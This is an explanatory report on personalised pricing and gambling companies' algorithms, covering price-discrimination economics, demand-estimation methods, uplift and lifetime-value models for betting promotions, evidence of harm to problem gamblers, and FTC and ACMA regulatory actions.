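# Personalised Pricing and Gambling Algorithms: How They Extract Money, the Evidence of Harm, and the Law

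## Personalised prices, targeted gambling offers and the terms needed to discuss them

Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set a price or discount for them. Gambling companies do something similar when they use customers' betting records to decide who gets a free bet, a rebate on losses or an invitation to a club for heavy spenders. Both depend on predicting how a person will respond to an offer. In 2026, US regulators and members of Congress were asking companies to explain both practices.

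In September 2025, volunteers filled online carts with identical groceries from one Safeway store in Seattle, at the same time, on the delivery platform Instacart. Some saw a total of $114.34 and others $123.93, according to *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), which reports a test that the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative ran with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In gambling, former employees of DraftKings, one of the largest US betting companies, told the *New York Times* that the company had tested a model that scored online-casino players every week, and that players with below-average scores got fewer incentives. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) quotes their account, along with the company's reply that other businesses market themselves with the same sort of tools.

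### Prices that change and prices that differ

*Dynamic pricing* changes a price over time as demand, supply or stock changes. An air fare rises as the plane fills, but everyone who looks at the same moment may still see the same fare. *Personalised pricing* can give people different prices at the same moment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, describes it as using personal data to set prices by what a company believes an individual will spend. A shop that emails a 20% coupon only to customers who have stopped buying is also personalising its prices, even though the listed price stays the same. Campaigners call the practice *surveillance pricing*, a term also used in some laws.

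A shopper using a single browser can't easily tell the two apart. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *Personalised Pricing* that if someone looks at a plane ticket and finds it more expensive the next day, the plane may have filled up, or the airline may have noticed the first visit and taken it as a sign of serious interest. Shops also show different prices at random to learn how buyers react. This is called A/B testing, and the OECD, a policy organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes it from personalised pricing. The Instacart volunteers may well have encountered a test of this kind. Their age, income, race and gender did not explain who saw the higher prices, and according to Fortune (2025), the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay.

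*Price discrimination* is the older and broader economic term for charging buyers different prices for the same thing. The term does not imply prejudice, and student cinema tickets are an example. Economists distinguish three degrees. In first-degree price discrimination, each buyer pays the most they are willing to pay. In the second degree, the price depends on the quantity, so a big box of popcorn costs less per gram, and buyers choose their price by choosing a size. In the third degree, the price depends on the buyer's group, such as students or children. As sellers divide buyers into smaller groups by neighbourhood, device and past purchases, third-degree pricing moves closer to first-degree pricing, which Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius treat as a benchmark that no real seller is likely to reach.

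They also give three conditions for any of this to work. The seller must be able to tell buyers apart, have enough market power to charge more than cost, and be able to stop buyers from reselling to one another. An online betting account meets these conditions unusually well. The operator knows who the customer is and has a record of every bet, it often holds one of a limited number of licences, and customers can't resell their bonuses.

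### What buyers gain and what sellers can take

*Willingness to pay* is the most a person would pay for a thing. Suppose three travellers want the same kind of hotel room and would pay up to $200, $140 and $80 for it, and each room costs the hotel $40 to provide. If the hotel has to charge everyone the same price, its most profitable choice is $140. The first two travellers book, the third does not, and the hotel makes a profit of $200. The first traveller pays $60 less than she was willing to pay. That $60 is the *consumer surplus*, the total difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

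If the hotel instead charges each traveller exactly their limit, it makes $300, all three get a room, and the consumer surplus is zero. Real companies have to estimate these limits and usually charge only part of the estimate, so actual cases fall between the two. Whether travellers as a group gain or lose depends on the details.

Few sellers can observe anyone's limit directly, but they can estimate *elasticity*, which is how strongly buying responds to a change in price or to an offer. If a 10% price rise makes a group buy 20% less, its elasticity is 2 (strictly, minus 2); if the group buys only 5% less, it is 0.5. A seller that can tell the groups apart raises the price for people who barely react and saves its discounts for people who react strongly. Staples, the US office-supply chain, did a crude version of this online by charging less to visitors who had a competing shop within 20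 miles, since they could easily go elsewhere.

### The price of a bet

Gambling also has a price, although no one posts it. The *house edge* is the share of each stake that the operator keeps on average. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, but a winning number pays as if there were 36, so the edge is 2/38, or about 5.3%. The *expected loss* is the stake times the house edge. A $20 bet costs $1 on average at a 5% edge and $4 at a 20% edge. Combining bets can easily produce an edge of about 20%. If four independent bets each carry a 5% edge and the ticket pays only when all four win, the bettor gets back 0.95⁴, or about 81 cents on the dollar, on average, so the edge is about 19%.

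Betting more often multiplies the cost. One $20 bet a week at a 5% edge costs about $52 a year. Twenty such bets a day cost $20 a day, or $7,300 a year, and placing that many is not hard on a phone when people can bet on the next pitch.

Bettors cannot see this price in a single bet. On a $20 even-chance bet with a 5% edge, the bettor either wins $18 or loses $20, although the average loss is $1. *More Americans see gambling on sports as an investment tool* (Dyos, 2025) reports that DraftKings' chief executive, Jason Robins, says most bettors know they are likely to lose money in the long run. Even if they do, they may not know whether to expect to lose 5 cents or 20 cents of each dollar they bet.

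A *promotion* is a bonus bet, free spin, improved odds, cashback or gift that a company offers to get someone to gamble. It works as a personal discount on the expected loss, and its purpose is to raise total spending. It is profitable only if it goes to people who will bet enough extra because of it. For example, a $10 free bet that returns only the winnings, on an even chance that pays $9, costs the operator $4.50 on average. If it leads a customer to stake another $200 of his own money at a 5% edge, he loses $10 on average and the operator makes $5.50 overall. If he would have staked the $200 anyway, the operator has given away $4.50.

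The conditions on a promotion matter as much as its face value. *DraftKings Sued Over Its 'Deceptive' $1,000 Bonus Bet Offer* (Leach and Robison, 2023) describes a lawsuit over a bonus of up to $1,000 that DraftKings advertised to new customers in Massachusetts. According to the lawsuit, customers had to deposit $5,000 and bet $25,000 within 90 days to get the full amount. That means betting about $278 a day. The expected loss on $25,000 of bets is $1,250 at a 5% edge, and it exceeds the bonus's face value at any edge above 4%.

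### One prediction, two kinds of customer

A grocer offering coupons and a casino offering free spins face the same statistical problem of predicting which customers will change their behaviour enough to cover the cost of the offer. Their methods also overlap. Nair (2016) describes a project for the casino company MGM that adapted models of consumer response from marketing science to decide which gamblers should get which promotions.

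A shopper who gets no discount usually has cause to complain, because he pays more for the same milk, but a gambler who gets no bonus may be better off. The casino gives better terms to responsive players, who end up losing more money if the model is right.

Whether that counts as harm depends on what the money buys. A shopper who pays too much for milk still gets the milk. Lori Kalani, the chief responsible gambling officer at DraftKings, and Joe Maloney, the president of the Sports Betting Alliance, a trade body, both argue that bettors get entertainment for their losses. This is surely right for many customers, whose expected loss resembles the price of a cinema ticket. But the argument depends on the bettor wanting to make the bet, all things considered, and some gamblers do not. They set limits and break them, or try to quit and go back. Their willingness to pay reflects the strength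 of a compulsion, so the fact that they paid doesn't show that the bet was worth it to them. Much of the dispute over gambling algorithms is about how many customers are in this position, how much of the revenue comes from them, and whether companies can identify them.

### From the fixed price to the betting app

Fixed prices are fairly recent. When J.C. Penney opened in 1902, haggling was still normal in American shops, and the chain made low fixed prices part of its appeal. Airlines moved away from fixed prices after Congress deregulated US air fares in 1978, selling cheap seats early and holding others back for business travellers who book late. Supermarket loyalty cards then linked each purchase to a household, which let shops send different coupons to different homes.

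The web made it easier for sellers to experiment with prices. In 2000, Amazon customers found that DVD prices dropped when they deleted their cookies, the small files that let a site recognise returning visitors. Amazon said it had been testing prices and had not used demographic profiles, and it refunded the affected customers. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber later made millions of people familiar with fares that rise with demand, but a surge that applies to every rider in an area is dynamic pricing, not personalised pricing.

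Casinos had loyalty cards by the 1980s. A gambler put the card into a slot machine, and the casino recorded every stake and gave out meals and hotel rooms in proportion to what it expected the gambler to lose. Phones extended that record to every bet, wherever the customer was. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept most states from legalising sports betting, and companies entered one state after another with what Fortune (2020) called a "flurry of promos". Sports Business Daily (2020) reported that by January 2020 firms were judging their marketing by the money they expected each new bettor to bring in over the long term. More recently, prediction markets, where people trade contracts on the outcome of events, have reduced DraftKings' share of the business, according to Fortune (2026).

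It is less clear how far personalised pricing has spread in ordinary shops. The retail analyst Neil Saunders, in Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), thinks it is not yet widespread among mainstream retailers but is becoming more common. The FTC (2026) was still collecting basic facts in October, when it ordered nine large airlines, ride-hailing companies and other firms to hand over details of their practices.

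### The harms in question

The most obvious complaint is overpayment, which should be measured against the single price that the shop would otherwise have charged everyone. No shopper ever sees that price. The Seattle volunteers who saw a total of $123.93 would have paid $9.59 more than those shown the lowest total if they had bought (the test stopped before checkout), but that only compares one shopper's total with another's. In gambling, the equivalent of overpayment is the loss that a person would have avoided without the offer.

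Unequal treatment can arise without anyone intending it. Staples' rule took no account of income, but customers on lower incomes paid more on average because fewer of them had a rival shop nearby. Some offers may also exploit customers' mistakes. The plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case allege that DraftKings designed its $1,000 promotion to mislead newcomers about what they would receive.

Addiction and debt are mainly harms of gambling rather than personalised pricing. *He Lost Everything Betting on Sports — Except for VIP Perks at DraftKings* (Pearson, Simani and Park, 2026) tells the story of Joe Early, who staked more than a million dollars in two years and lost more than $100,000, along with his home and jobs, while DraftKings rewarded him with steak dinners and trips. The company says it sent him hundreds of messages about responsible gambling.

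Loss of trust can affect even people who never pay a higher price. The OECD (2018) warned that hidden or deceptive personalised pricing could make people less willing to buy online at all. It also noted a possible benefit, since lower prices for people with less to spend may bring in buyers whom a uniform price shuts out. Any assessment of the harms should weigh this benefit against them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

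Company documents and former employees provide the most direct evidence of how these systems work. They can show what a team designed a model to predict and which warnings managers heard. They seldom reveal how many customers the model affected, and a former employee may know only one part of the firm. Official statements also leave out information. DraftKings told three members of Congress that it does not target likely losers, but it withheld the loss and revenue figures (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*).

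Economists use theory to work out what follows from stated assumptions about buyers, sellers and competition. In theory, personalised prices can help or hurt shoppers, depending on those assumptions. Finding out which assumptions hold in the grocery trade requires measurement.

Randomised trials are the best way to establish cause and effect. If chance alone decides who gets an offer, the offer explains any systematic difference in what people do afterwards. However, most trials are short, while debt and addiction can take years to develop. A company that runs its own trials can also choose which ones to publish.

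Outsiders can run tests without the company's permission. Matched shoppers can prove that prices differ, but not why. An undercover bettor, such as the reporter in *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP* (Pearson and Alcantara, 2026), can show what happened to one account, but can tell us little about how often it happens to others.

Account and bank records cover thousands of people and do not depend on memory. But companies aim promotions at people who already bet heavily, so a raw comparison will find that people who get bonuses lose more, even if the bonuses have no effect. Nair's models therefore include a correction for targeting. Records from one operator also omit what customers lose elsewhere.

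Before-and-after comparisons track a place through a change, such as the legalisation of online betting, and compare it with places without that change. They can detect bankruptcies and other effects across a whole population. However, they measure the combined effect of advertising, convenience and algorithms, and can rarely isolate the effect of targeting.

Surveys are the only direct way to learn what people think is fair, and they reach gamblers whose problems do not show up in any one company's records. They are a poor way to measure how common a practice is when people cannot see it. In a 2016 survey of 1,233 Dutch adults by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 57% said they had never experienced online price discrimination, but most of them probably had no way to tell.

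## How a company works out a price for one person

To set a price for one person, a company collects data about its customers, shows some of them random prices, and uses the results to estimate how likely each kind of customer is to buy at each price. It then picks the price with the highest expected profit for that person and tests it against the old one. Many sellers stop partway, for instance by running a price test and then charging everyone the winning price.

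### Collecting the data

Much of what is publicly known about the data used in personalised pricing comes from an FTC study of *intermediaries*, the software vendors and consultancies that help shops set prices. The FTC ordered eight of them to describe their products in July 2024 and published its staff's first findings in January 2025 (FTC, 2025).

Shops often supply their own records, such as past purchases, birthdays and loyalty accounts. A shop's website also gets a visitor's rough location from the IP address, and the device type and language setting from the browser. Some tools log how far someone scrolls down a page, whether they highlight a product's name with the cursor, and how much of a video they watch. Companies can add outside data from booking systems, review sites, call-tracking services and data brokers. Some vendors' software merges all this into one profile, tied to a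 cookie or to the email address the shopper enters at checkout.

The staff gave examples of what a company might infer, such as that someone who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive is short of money, or that a person who picks fast delivery for infant formula is a rushed parent who won't object to the price. These are guesses, but *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites work by the economist Benjamin Shiller, who found that browsing history alone is a very good guide to what people will pay. The paper also identifies AI shopping agents as a newer source of this information. An agent that shops faithfully for someone can reveal through its behaviour what that person is willing to pay, even if the seller has no record of them.

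None of these records shows the most a person would pay. A purchase at $20 shows that the buyer's limit was at least $20, and a visit without a purchase may only mean that the person was browsing. To set a price from this data, the company has to learn how similar people respond when the price changes.

### Why the prices have to vary at random

Old sales records can mislead a company badly about how price affects sales. Suppose a shop charges $10 for umbrellas on dry days and sells 20, and charges $15 on wet days and sells 60. A program given only the prices and sales will predict that raising the price increases sales, when in fact rain caused both to rise. Similarly, if a shop sends coupons to people it expects to lose, the coupons may seem to drive them away.

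*Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption* (2026), a paper on pricing access to AI language models, concludes that a seller needs to set prices at random for at least one phase, because past prices already reflect the seller's guesses about what customers value.

Such a test is easy to get wrong. The company has to record the odds each person had of seeing each price. It also has to show every price to every kind of customer, because if no regular customer saw $18, the company can't tell how regulars respond to that price. Counting a visit as a refusal when the page timed out makes demand look weaker than it is, because the shopper didn't turn down the offer.

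The bigger constraint is the number of customers. To tell reliably whether a higher price cuts the share of buyers from 33% to 30%, a company needs roughly 3,800 shoppers at each price. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms usually deal with this: they try a handful of levels, compare the averages and adopt the best one. This method can miss a better, untested level, and it ignores differences between people.

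### Estimating one person's chance of buying

Nobody visits a shop 3,800 times, so a company cannot measure one person's response to price in this way. The purchase probability it assigns to a customer is the estimated rate among people with similar records. In *Scalable Price Targeting* (2019), Dubé and Misra worked with a large digital firm that ran a big randomised price experiment. They used the *lasso*, a statistical method that drops characteristics which add little to a prediction, to find out which of the firm's many facts about its customers mattered. They then used the resulting model to calculate a targeted price for each customer. They describe this as an extreme form of third-degree, or group, price discrimination.

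Other models use explicit groups. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) reports on a company that sells airline seat options. A decision tree sorts bookings into segments by their characteristics, and each segment has its own estimated elasticity and prices.

A company with hundreds of characteristics for each customer and only a few prices will struggle to separate the effect of price from everything else. *Double machine learning* does this with two models. One predicts how likely a customer is to buy, using everything the company knows except the price. The other uses the same information to predict the price the customer would see. The company subtracts each prediction from the actual result, leaving the parts of the purchase and the price that the customer's data cannot explain. It then estimates the effect of price from the relationship between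 these two leftovers.

For example, suppose the models predict that a certain kind of shopper will see a price of $20 and buy 33% of the time. Some of these shoppers happen to see $23, and 23% of them buy. The price was $3 above the prediction and the buying rate was 10 percentage points below it, so each extra dollar lowers the buying rate by about 3.3 percentage points. Companies normally fit the two models on one part of the data and do the subtraction on another, so that quirks of the first part don't distort the estimate.

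In a randomised test, the company already knows the probability of each price, so the second prediction is easy. With old sales data, the method corrects only for what the company recorded. If a hotel clerk quoted a higher rate because a guest wore an expensive watch, and nobody recorded the watch, the estimate will still be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues used a version of this method to predict the effects of untested levels. Their data came from one week in August 2021, when a large social media platform offered some users money for posting videos, at four randomly assigned levels. The researchers hid one level at a time from their model and had it predict that level's average effect. Its predictions were off by 2.25% on average, compared with 7% to 44% for other methods. So a company probably doesn't need to try every price. But this tested only averages, which are much easier to predict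 than one person's response. To judge rewards tailored to individuals across the whole range, including levels the platform never offered, the researchers had to use outcomes generated by another model.

### Choosing the price

Once a company has a purchase probability for each price, the last calculation is short:

expected profit = (price − cost) × purchase probability

Raising the price increases the profit on each sale but makes the person less likely to buy, and the best price is where these two effects balance. According to *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026), a machine-learning team typically estimates demand first, and then an optimisation team takes those estimates as given and looks for the most profitable price.

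Suppose a company has two potential buyers for a product that costs it $10 to supply. Buyer A's probability of buying at price *p* is 1 − *p*/40, so she has a 50% chance of buying at $20 and no chance at $40. Buyer B's probability is 1 − *p*/30, so he has no chance of buying at $30. In other words, A's willingness to pay is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $40, and B's anywhere between $0 and $30.

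If both buyers must get the same price, expected sales are the sum of the two probabilities, 2 − 7*p*/120, and expected profit is (*p* − 10)(2 − 7*p*/120). Profit is highest where its derivative is zero, at *p* = 310/14, or about $22.14. If the seller can tell the buyers apart, it does the calculation separately for each. When the probability of buying falls in a straight line as the price rises, the best price is halfway between the cost and the price at which that probability reaches zero. That gives (10 + 40)/2 = $25 for A and (10 + 30)/2 = $20 for B.

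A buyer's expected surplus is the chance that they buy multiplied by the average gap between their limit and the price when they do. At $25, A has a 37.5% chance of buying and an average gap of $7.50, so A's expected surplus is $2.81.

| | One common price | Personal prices |
|---|---|---|
| Price for A | $22.14 | $25.00 |
| Price for B | $22.14 | $20.00 |
| Chance that A buys | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| Chance that B buys | 26.2% | 33.3% |
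| Expected number of sales | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Seller's expected profit | $8.60 | $8.96 |
| A's expected surplus | $3.99 | $2.81 |
| B's expected surplus | $1.03 | $1.67 |
| Total consumer surplus | $5.01 | $4.48 |

(The two surpluses at the common price add up to $5.01 before rounding.)

A loses $1.17 and B gains 64 cents, so the buyers together lose about 54 cents. The seller gains only 36 cents, and the other 18 cents go to no one. This is because some sales move from A to B. The seller no longer sells to A when she would have paid between $22.14 and $25, but now sells to B when he would have paid between $20 and $22.14, so the product sometimes goes to someone who values it less. The expected number of sales stays the same because each buyer's probability of buying falls in a straight line as the price rises, and both might still buy at the common price.

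The seller's gain also depends on identifying each buyer correctly. If it mixes up the two buyers and charges A $20 and B $25, it earns $7.50, which is less than it would have made by charging both the same price. At these two prices, the seller has to identify buyers correctly about 76% of the time before personal pricing earns more than the common price. A seller with unreliable data would do better to move both prices closer to $22.14.

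The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body for technology firms, takes this argument further. It argues that because estimates are imprecise, many stores deliberately charge less than their best guess of what a customer would pay. Some surely do, because a price that is too high loses the whole sale, but this isn't a general rule. Buyer A's willingness to pay averages $20, yet the best price for her is $25. She is more likely to buy at $20, but not by enough to make up for the store earning $10 on the sale instead of $15.

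### Learning while selling, and testing again

A random price test costs the company money because some shoppers see prices that turn out to earn less. *Bandit algorithms* reduce this cost by learning from sales while the test is still running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide his coins between trying new machines and playing the best one so far, and a seller faces the same choice among prices. The algorithm begins by spreading shoppers across several prices, then gradually sends more of them to the prices that earn the most. It keeps sending a few to the other prices in case the early results were due to chance. A *contextual* bandit also uses data about each shopper, so it can settle on different prices for different people.

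The most profitable price for Buyer B is $20. Each time the seller tests $15 on him, it gives up 83 cents of expected profit, and at $28 it gives up $2.13. Between $17 and $23 it gives up at most 30 cents, so the seller loses less by experimenting close to the price that is probably right. The algorithm in *SALE* (2026) draws random prices from a range specific to each buyer, re-estimates what buyers value, and uses the new estimate to set the next range. Narrower ranges reduce the profit lost in each experiment, so the algorithm can experiment for longer.

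In *Prediction-Assisted Pricing*, a policy that learned only from live customers lost revenue early on, because its estimates for every combination of customer group and product were uncertain at the start. A company with years of data therefore has an advantage, even if those data alone can't establish the effect of price.

After choosing its personal prices, a careful company tests them in a second randomised trial, in which some customers get those prices and others get the old one. It does this because the price with the highest estimated profit is often one whose profit the company has overestimated. Dubé and Misra checked their targeted prices in a second field test, reported in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, the published version of their study.

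The airline-seat researchers ran their experiment from December 11, 2025 to May 20, 2026. At each login, the system chose at random whether to show the model's prices or the company's usual fixed ones. A traveller who logged in twice could see both, so the researchers credited each booking to the first version that appeared in their sample of the logs. They measured success by seat revenue per passenger, which is what the company wants to know. But that figure can rise because more people buy seats or because the same people pay more, and the difference would matter a great deal to passengers.

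### Practices that look alike

A *personal list price* is the plainest case of personalised pricing. A sees $25 on the page and B sees $20.

With a *personal coupon*, everyone sees $25 and B gets an email with $5 off. The money is the same in both cases, but the coupon looks friendlier, and A has no sign that B paid less. *How does online shopping affect offline price sensitivity?* (2025) treats targeted coupons and emails as the way a shop would give each customer a price fitted to their sensitivity. CCIA defends the practice by arguing that it mostly resembles discounts for price-sensitive people, who often have lower incomes. B's coupon fits that description, but A pays $2.86 more than the seller would have charged if it had to offer both the same price. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the FTC's draft policy of August 2026 warns companies against presenting a higher personal price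 as a loyalty discount.

*Search ranking* can make people spend different amounts even when each product has the same price for everyone. In one of the FTC staff's examples, a shop identifies someone as a new parent and puts expensive baby thermometers on the first page of their results. The parent can still find cheaper ones by scrolling further.

A *random price test*, or A/B test, sets prices without using any information about the shopper. James reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (2026) that Instacart says its tests were of this kind. A company can still use the results to set personalised prices if it links them to customer records. Testing buyers A and B without recording who they are leads to a single price of $22.14, while the same test with customer records attached leads to prices of $25 and $20. A contextual bandit shows a price that is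 partly fitted to the person and partly random.

### What the vendors' documents show

In the material they collected, the FTC's staff found tools that recommend prices, tools that sort customers into segments for advertising and coupons, and tools that rank search results. In the staff's example of segmenting, a pharmacy might leave its regular customers out of a special offer on over-the-counter medicines, since they will probably buy anyway, and send discount codes to occasional customers who seem to be drifting away. The intermediaries had at least 250 clients, including grocers, clothing shops, car rental companies, online casinos and sports-betting firms.

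Several vendors said their tools raise revenue by 2–5%, and several claimed that margins rise by 1–4%. These are the vendors' own figures, and margins can rise through lower costs as well as higher prices. The staff had not yet worked out the effects on prices.

The documents show that companies sell software that can take data about one person and return a price or discount for that person. They are much weaker evidence of how often shops use it that way. The 250 clients include wholesalers, and some of the tools set prices for whole stores from sales of goods such as eggs, without using data on individuals. Revionics, one of the eight firms, told the Associated Press that it does not make software that recommends prices for specific individuals and does not use individual consumer data (Fortune, 2024). American Banker's *FTC probes JPMorgan Chase, MasterCard over consumer data privacy*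 describes Revionics's product as retail price optimisation software. If Revionics is right, its clients count towards the 250 but are not evidence of personalised pricing. By contrast, a letter by the US senators Warner, Hawley and colleagues (2025) quotes Fetcherr, which develops pricing systems for airlines, on using a customer's past purchases and lifetime value to the company.

The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote that several companies it had approached own patents on tracking shoppers' behaviour. The patents show that the companies thought these methods worth protecting, but not that they use them, since companies patent many things they never use.

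Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, went further than its staff in the agency's announcement, saying that retailers "frequently use people's personal information" to set tailored prices. According to the same press release, the staff's examples were all hypothetical because the agency may publish what it learns in such studies only in aggregated or anonymous form. Khan may have seen documents that supported her statement, but the public has not.

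Two of the five commissioners voted against publishing the staff paper. Ferguson objected to releasing "hypothetical use cases rather than robust factual findings" while the staff were still gathering facts, and said he was confident the finished study would be valuable (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). His description of the paper is fair, but the finished study never came out. Ferguson became chair days after his dissent and closed the public comment period less than a week after it had opened (Retail Brew, *New FTC chair shuts down public comment on retailers' surveillance pricing*, 2025). He also ended the study and said he would not release its full findings (Smalley, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*, 2026).

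In October 2026 the FTC said it had "learned nothing about actual pricing decisions" from the 2024 study, because it had questioned middlemen. Its new orders went to nine companies that deal with consumers directly: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. They have 45 days from receiving the orders to answer, so the first replies are due in mid-December.

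## How gambling companies predict losses and aim promotions

An online betting company records every stake, so it can estimate how much each customer will lose and test which offers make them lose more. *The Privacy Parlay*, a law-school article, describes how operators combine data from government-required identity checks with a customer's activity in the app to build one profile.

Casinos were buying predictions like these before most Americans could legally bet on a phone. Axios' *Casinos are using AI for even greater advantage* (2019) described IKASI, a startup whose software predicted which gamblers would spend or lose a lot and which incentives would keep them playing. It also mentioned Optimove, which fine-tuned marketing campaigns for clients including Caesars and MGM.

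### The models and what companies do with them

*Lifetime value* is the amount a company expects to win from a customer before he leaves. The company estimates it from his deposits, his stakes, the games he plays and how his first weeks compare with those of earlier customers. In the simplest version, it multiplies his expected weekly loss by the number of weeks he is likely to stay. If he loses $40 a week on average and there is a 10% chance each week that he stops for good, he can be expected to stay for about 10 weeks and lose about $400. The company uses this figure to decide how much to spend on attracting and keeping people like him. *Why Professional Gamblers Act like Addicts*, an article in the newsletter How Gambling Works, calls lifetime value "highly correlated with addiction", though not the same thing.

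If the chance of leaving fell to 5% a week, the same customer would stay for about 20 weeks and be worth $800. That is why companies also predict *churn*, the industry's term for customers leaving. They estimate the probability that a customer is about to stop from signs such as a long gap since the last bet, shrinking deposits or unopened emails. A high probability can trigger a phone call or a free bet. Someone who is struggling to quit can show the same signs as someone who is bored with betting.

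An *uplift model* predicts how much an offer would change what a person does. It uses a customer's account history and the results of earlier offers to estimate how much more they would lose with a bonus than without one. The company then sends the bonus to customers whose predicted extra loss is greater than the cost of the bonus.

A company can choose members for a *VIP programme* by ranking customers on their stakes, deposits or lifetime value. It invites those at the top and may then give them a personal host, credits and gifts. Pearson and Alcantara describe how DraftKings invited a ProPublica reporter after he deliberately bet like a problem gambler for a week. A ranking by spending also doesn't show where the money comes from. Parry (2024), in *Ex-NFL employee who embezzled $22M sues FanDuel alleging it fed gambling addiction*, reports on a former financial manager of the Jacksonville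 Jaguars who stole the money from the team and later sued the company.

*Recommendation models* decide which games and bets a customer sees first. Betby, a supplier of betting software, says its tools use a customer's past and current activity and the behaviour of similar customers. The model ranks the options, and the app arranges the screen to match. The order depends on what the company ranks by. Suppose a customer has a 30% chance of placing a $20 single bet with a 5% edge if he sees it first, and a 15% chance of placing a $20 four-part combination with a 19% edge if he sees that first. Ranking by the chance of a bet puts the single bet first, but ranking by expected revenue puts the combination first, because it earns the company 57 cents on average, compared with 30 cents for the single bet.

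A *live odds model* uses the score, injuries, weather and incoming bets to estimate the probability of each outcome. The company then adds its margin and posts the odds. If a team has a 60% chance of winning, a $20 bet at fair odds pays a profit of $13.33, while the same bet with a 5% edge for the company pays $11.67. Software can update the odds within seconds, so companies can sell bets on the next pitch. If everyone sees the same odds, this is dynamic rather than personalised pricing, but a company can still choose which live bets to promote to each customer. A lawsuit described by Front Office Sports alleges that FanDuel and DraftKings generate and market bets to fit each customer's wagering history and use of the app.

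Companies impose *stake limits* on customers who are likely to win. On the even-chance bet that wins $18 or loses $20, a bettor has to be right 52.6% of the time to break even. Someone who is right 54% of the time makes an average of 52 cents a bet, but a company would need more than 5,000 bets to distinguish this skill from luck with any confidence from the results alone. It can find out sooner by checking whether a customer regularly gets better odds than those offered just before the match starts. It can also check whether he bets just after news breaks, or only when there is a promotion. If a customer looks too skilled, the company may limit him to a few dollars a bet and stop his promotions.

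There is a reasonable case for limiting winners' bets, because a company that took unlimited bets from people with better forecasts would have to offer everyone else worse odds. But companies that cap winners also reward heavy losers, and CBS News' *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) describes both practices. According to How Gambling Works, professional gamblers respond by imitating losing customers to get the perks. They stand to lose money if they misjudge what the companies reward.

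### The Australian regulator's list

The clearest official summary is *AI and interactive gambling* (2026) by the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which enforces Australia's online gambling law. It sorts licensed betting companies' uses of AI into four types.

| Use | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting results and setting odds | Estimates the chance of each result, so that the company can set profitable odds | Sportsbet adds a margin to its estimated probability |
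| Personalising services and promotions | Adapts the app and the offers to each user | Sportsbet's recommendation engines choose home-page content and which odds to show |
| Creating content and features | Produces advertising, games and chatbots | Sportsbet's AI Assistant answers questions about some races |
| Detecting harm and fraud | Looks for harmful gambling, stolen cards and fake accounts | Playtech, a supplier, says it trains a model to recognise harmful patterns |

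ACMA worked from public information up to December 2025, including investor presentations, interviews with executives, press articles and research. It warned that some commentary is speculative and that some companies are reluctant to say how they use AI. Several of its examples are companies' own marketing claims. For instance, an executive at Bragg Gaming, another supplier, says its offers reflect a "nuanced understanding of player sentiment", which is poor evidence of how well they work. ACMA's list is more useful for showing that companies run promotion models and harm-detection models on much the same data. ACMA was concerned that companies using AI commercially may put engagement and revenue ahead of reducing harm.

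### Working out who gets the bonus

Suppose a company is considering giving two customers, X and Y, a $10 bonus each. X would lose $40 this week without the bonus and $75 with it. Y would lose $200 without it and $202 with it. For simplicity, assume that each bonus costs the company the full $10 and that the loss figures exclude it.

| | Customer X | Customer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss without the bonus | $40 | $200 |
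| Loss with the bonus | $75 | $202 |
| Uplift (extra loss) | $35 | $2 |
| Cost of the bonus | $10 | $10 |
| Company's gain from sending it | $25 | −$8 |

The bonus goes to X. Y is a far more valuable customer, but he would have bet the money anyway. A company that ranked people by lifetime value, or by how much they would lose after getting the bonus, would have sent it to Y and lost $8.

The company gains what the customer loses, and X, after counting the bonus, ends the week $25 poorer than he would have been without it. A bonus would have left Y $8 richer, so the company doesn't give him one.

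No one can observe X's losses both with and without the bonus in the same week. The company has to send the bonus to a random half of the customers who resemble X and compare their losses with those of the other half. Luck makes this comparison noisy. If X places forty $20 bets on even chances, he will lose $40 on average, but his actual result will typically be about $120 above or below that, and about a third of people who bet this way will finish the week ahead. A company can remove most of this noise by multiplying each person's stakes by the house edge and using that figure instead of their actual losses.

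### How the score can find people who are losing control

Suppose a third customer, Z, stopped gambling a month ago and is trying not to go back. He would lose nothing without a bonus, but if he got one he would start betting again and lose $300. His uplift is therefore $300, the highest of the three, so he is first in line for the offer. This can happen even if the model has no record of Z's gambling problem and no one at the company wants to find people like him. The model selects the people whose behaviour an offer would change the most, and difficulty in resisting an offer is one of the reasons behaviour changes.

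Differences in how customers respond to bonuses can have a large effect on who gets them. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are losing control of their gambling. Half of those 50 respond strongly to a bonus, compared with a tenth of everyone else. If the company sends bonuses only to customers who respond strongly, 25 of the 120 recipients are losing control. That group makes up 5% of customers but 21% of recipients. Most recipients still don't have a gambling problem, so managers who looked at a typical recipient would see nothing wrong.

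In an interview published by the DeGroote School of Business at McMaster University in Canada, a researcher cites the targeting of high-risk or younger players, because they respond more to rewards, as an example of marketing turning into manipulation.

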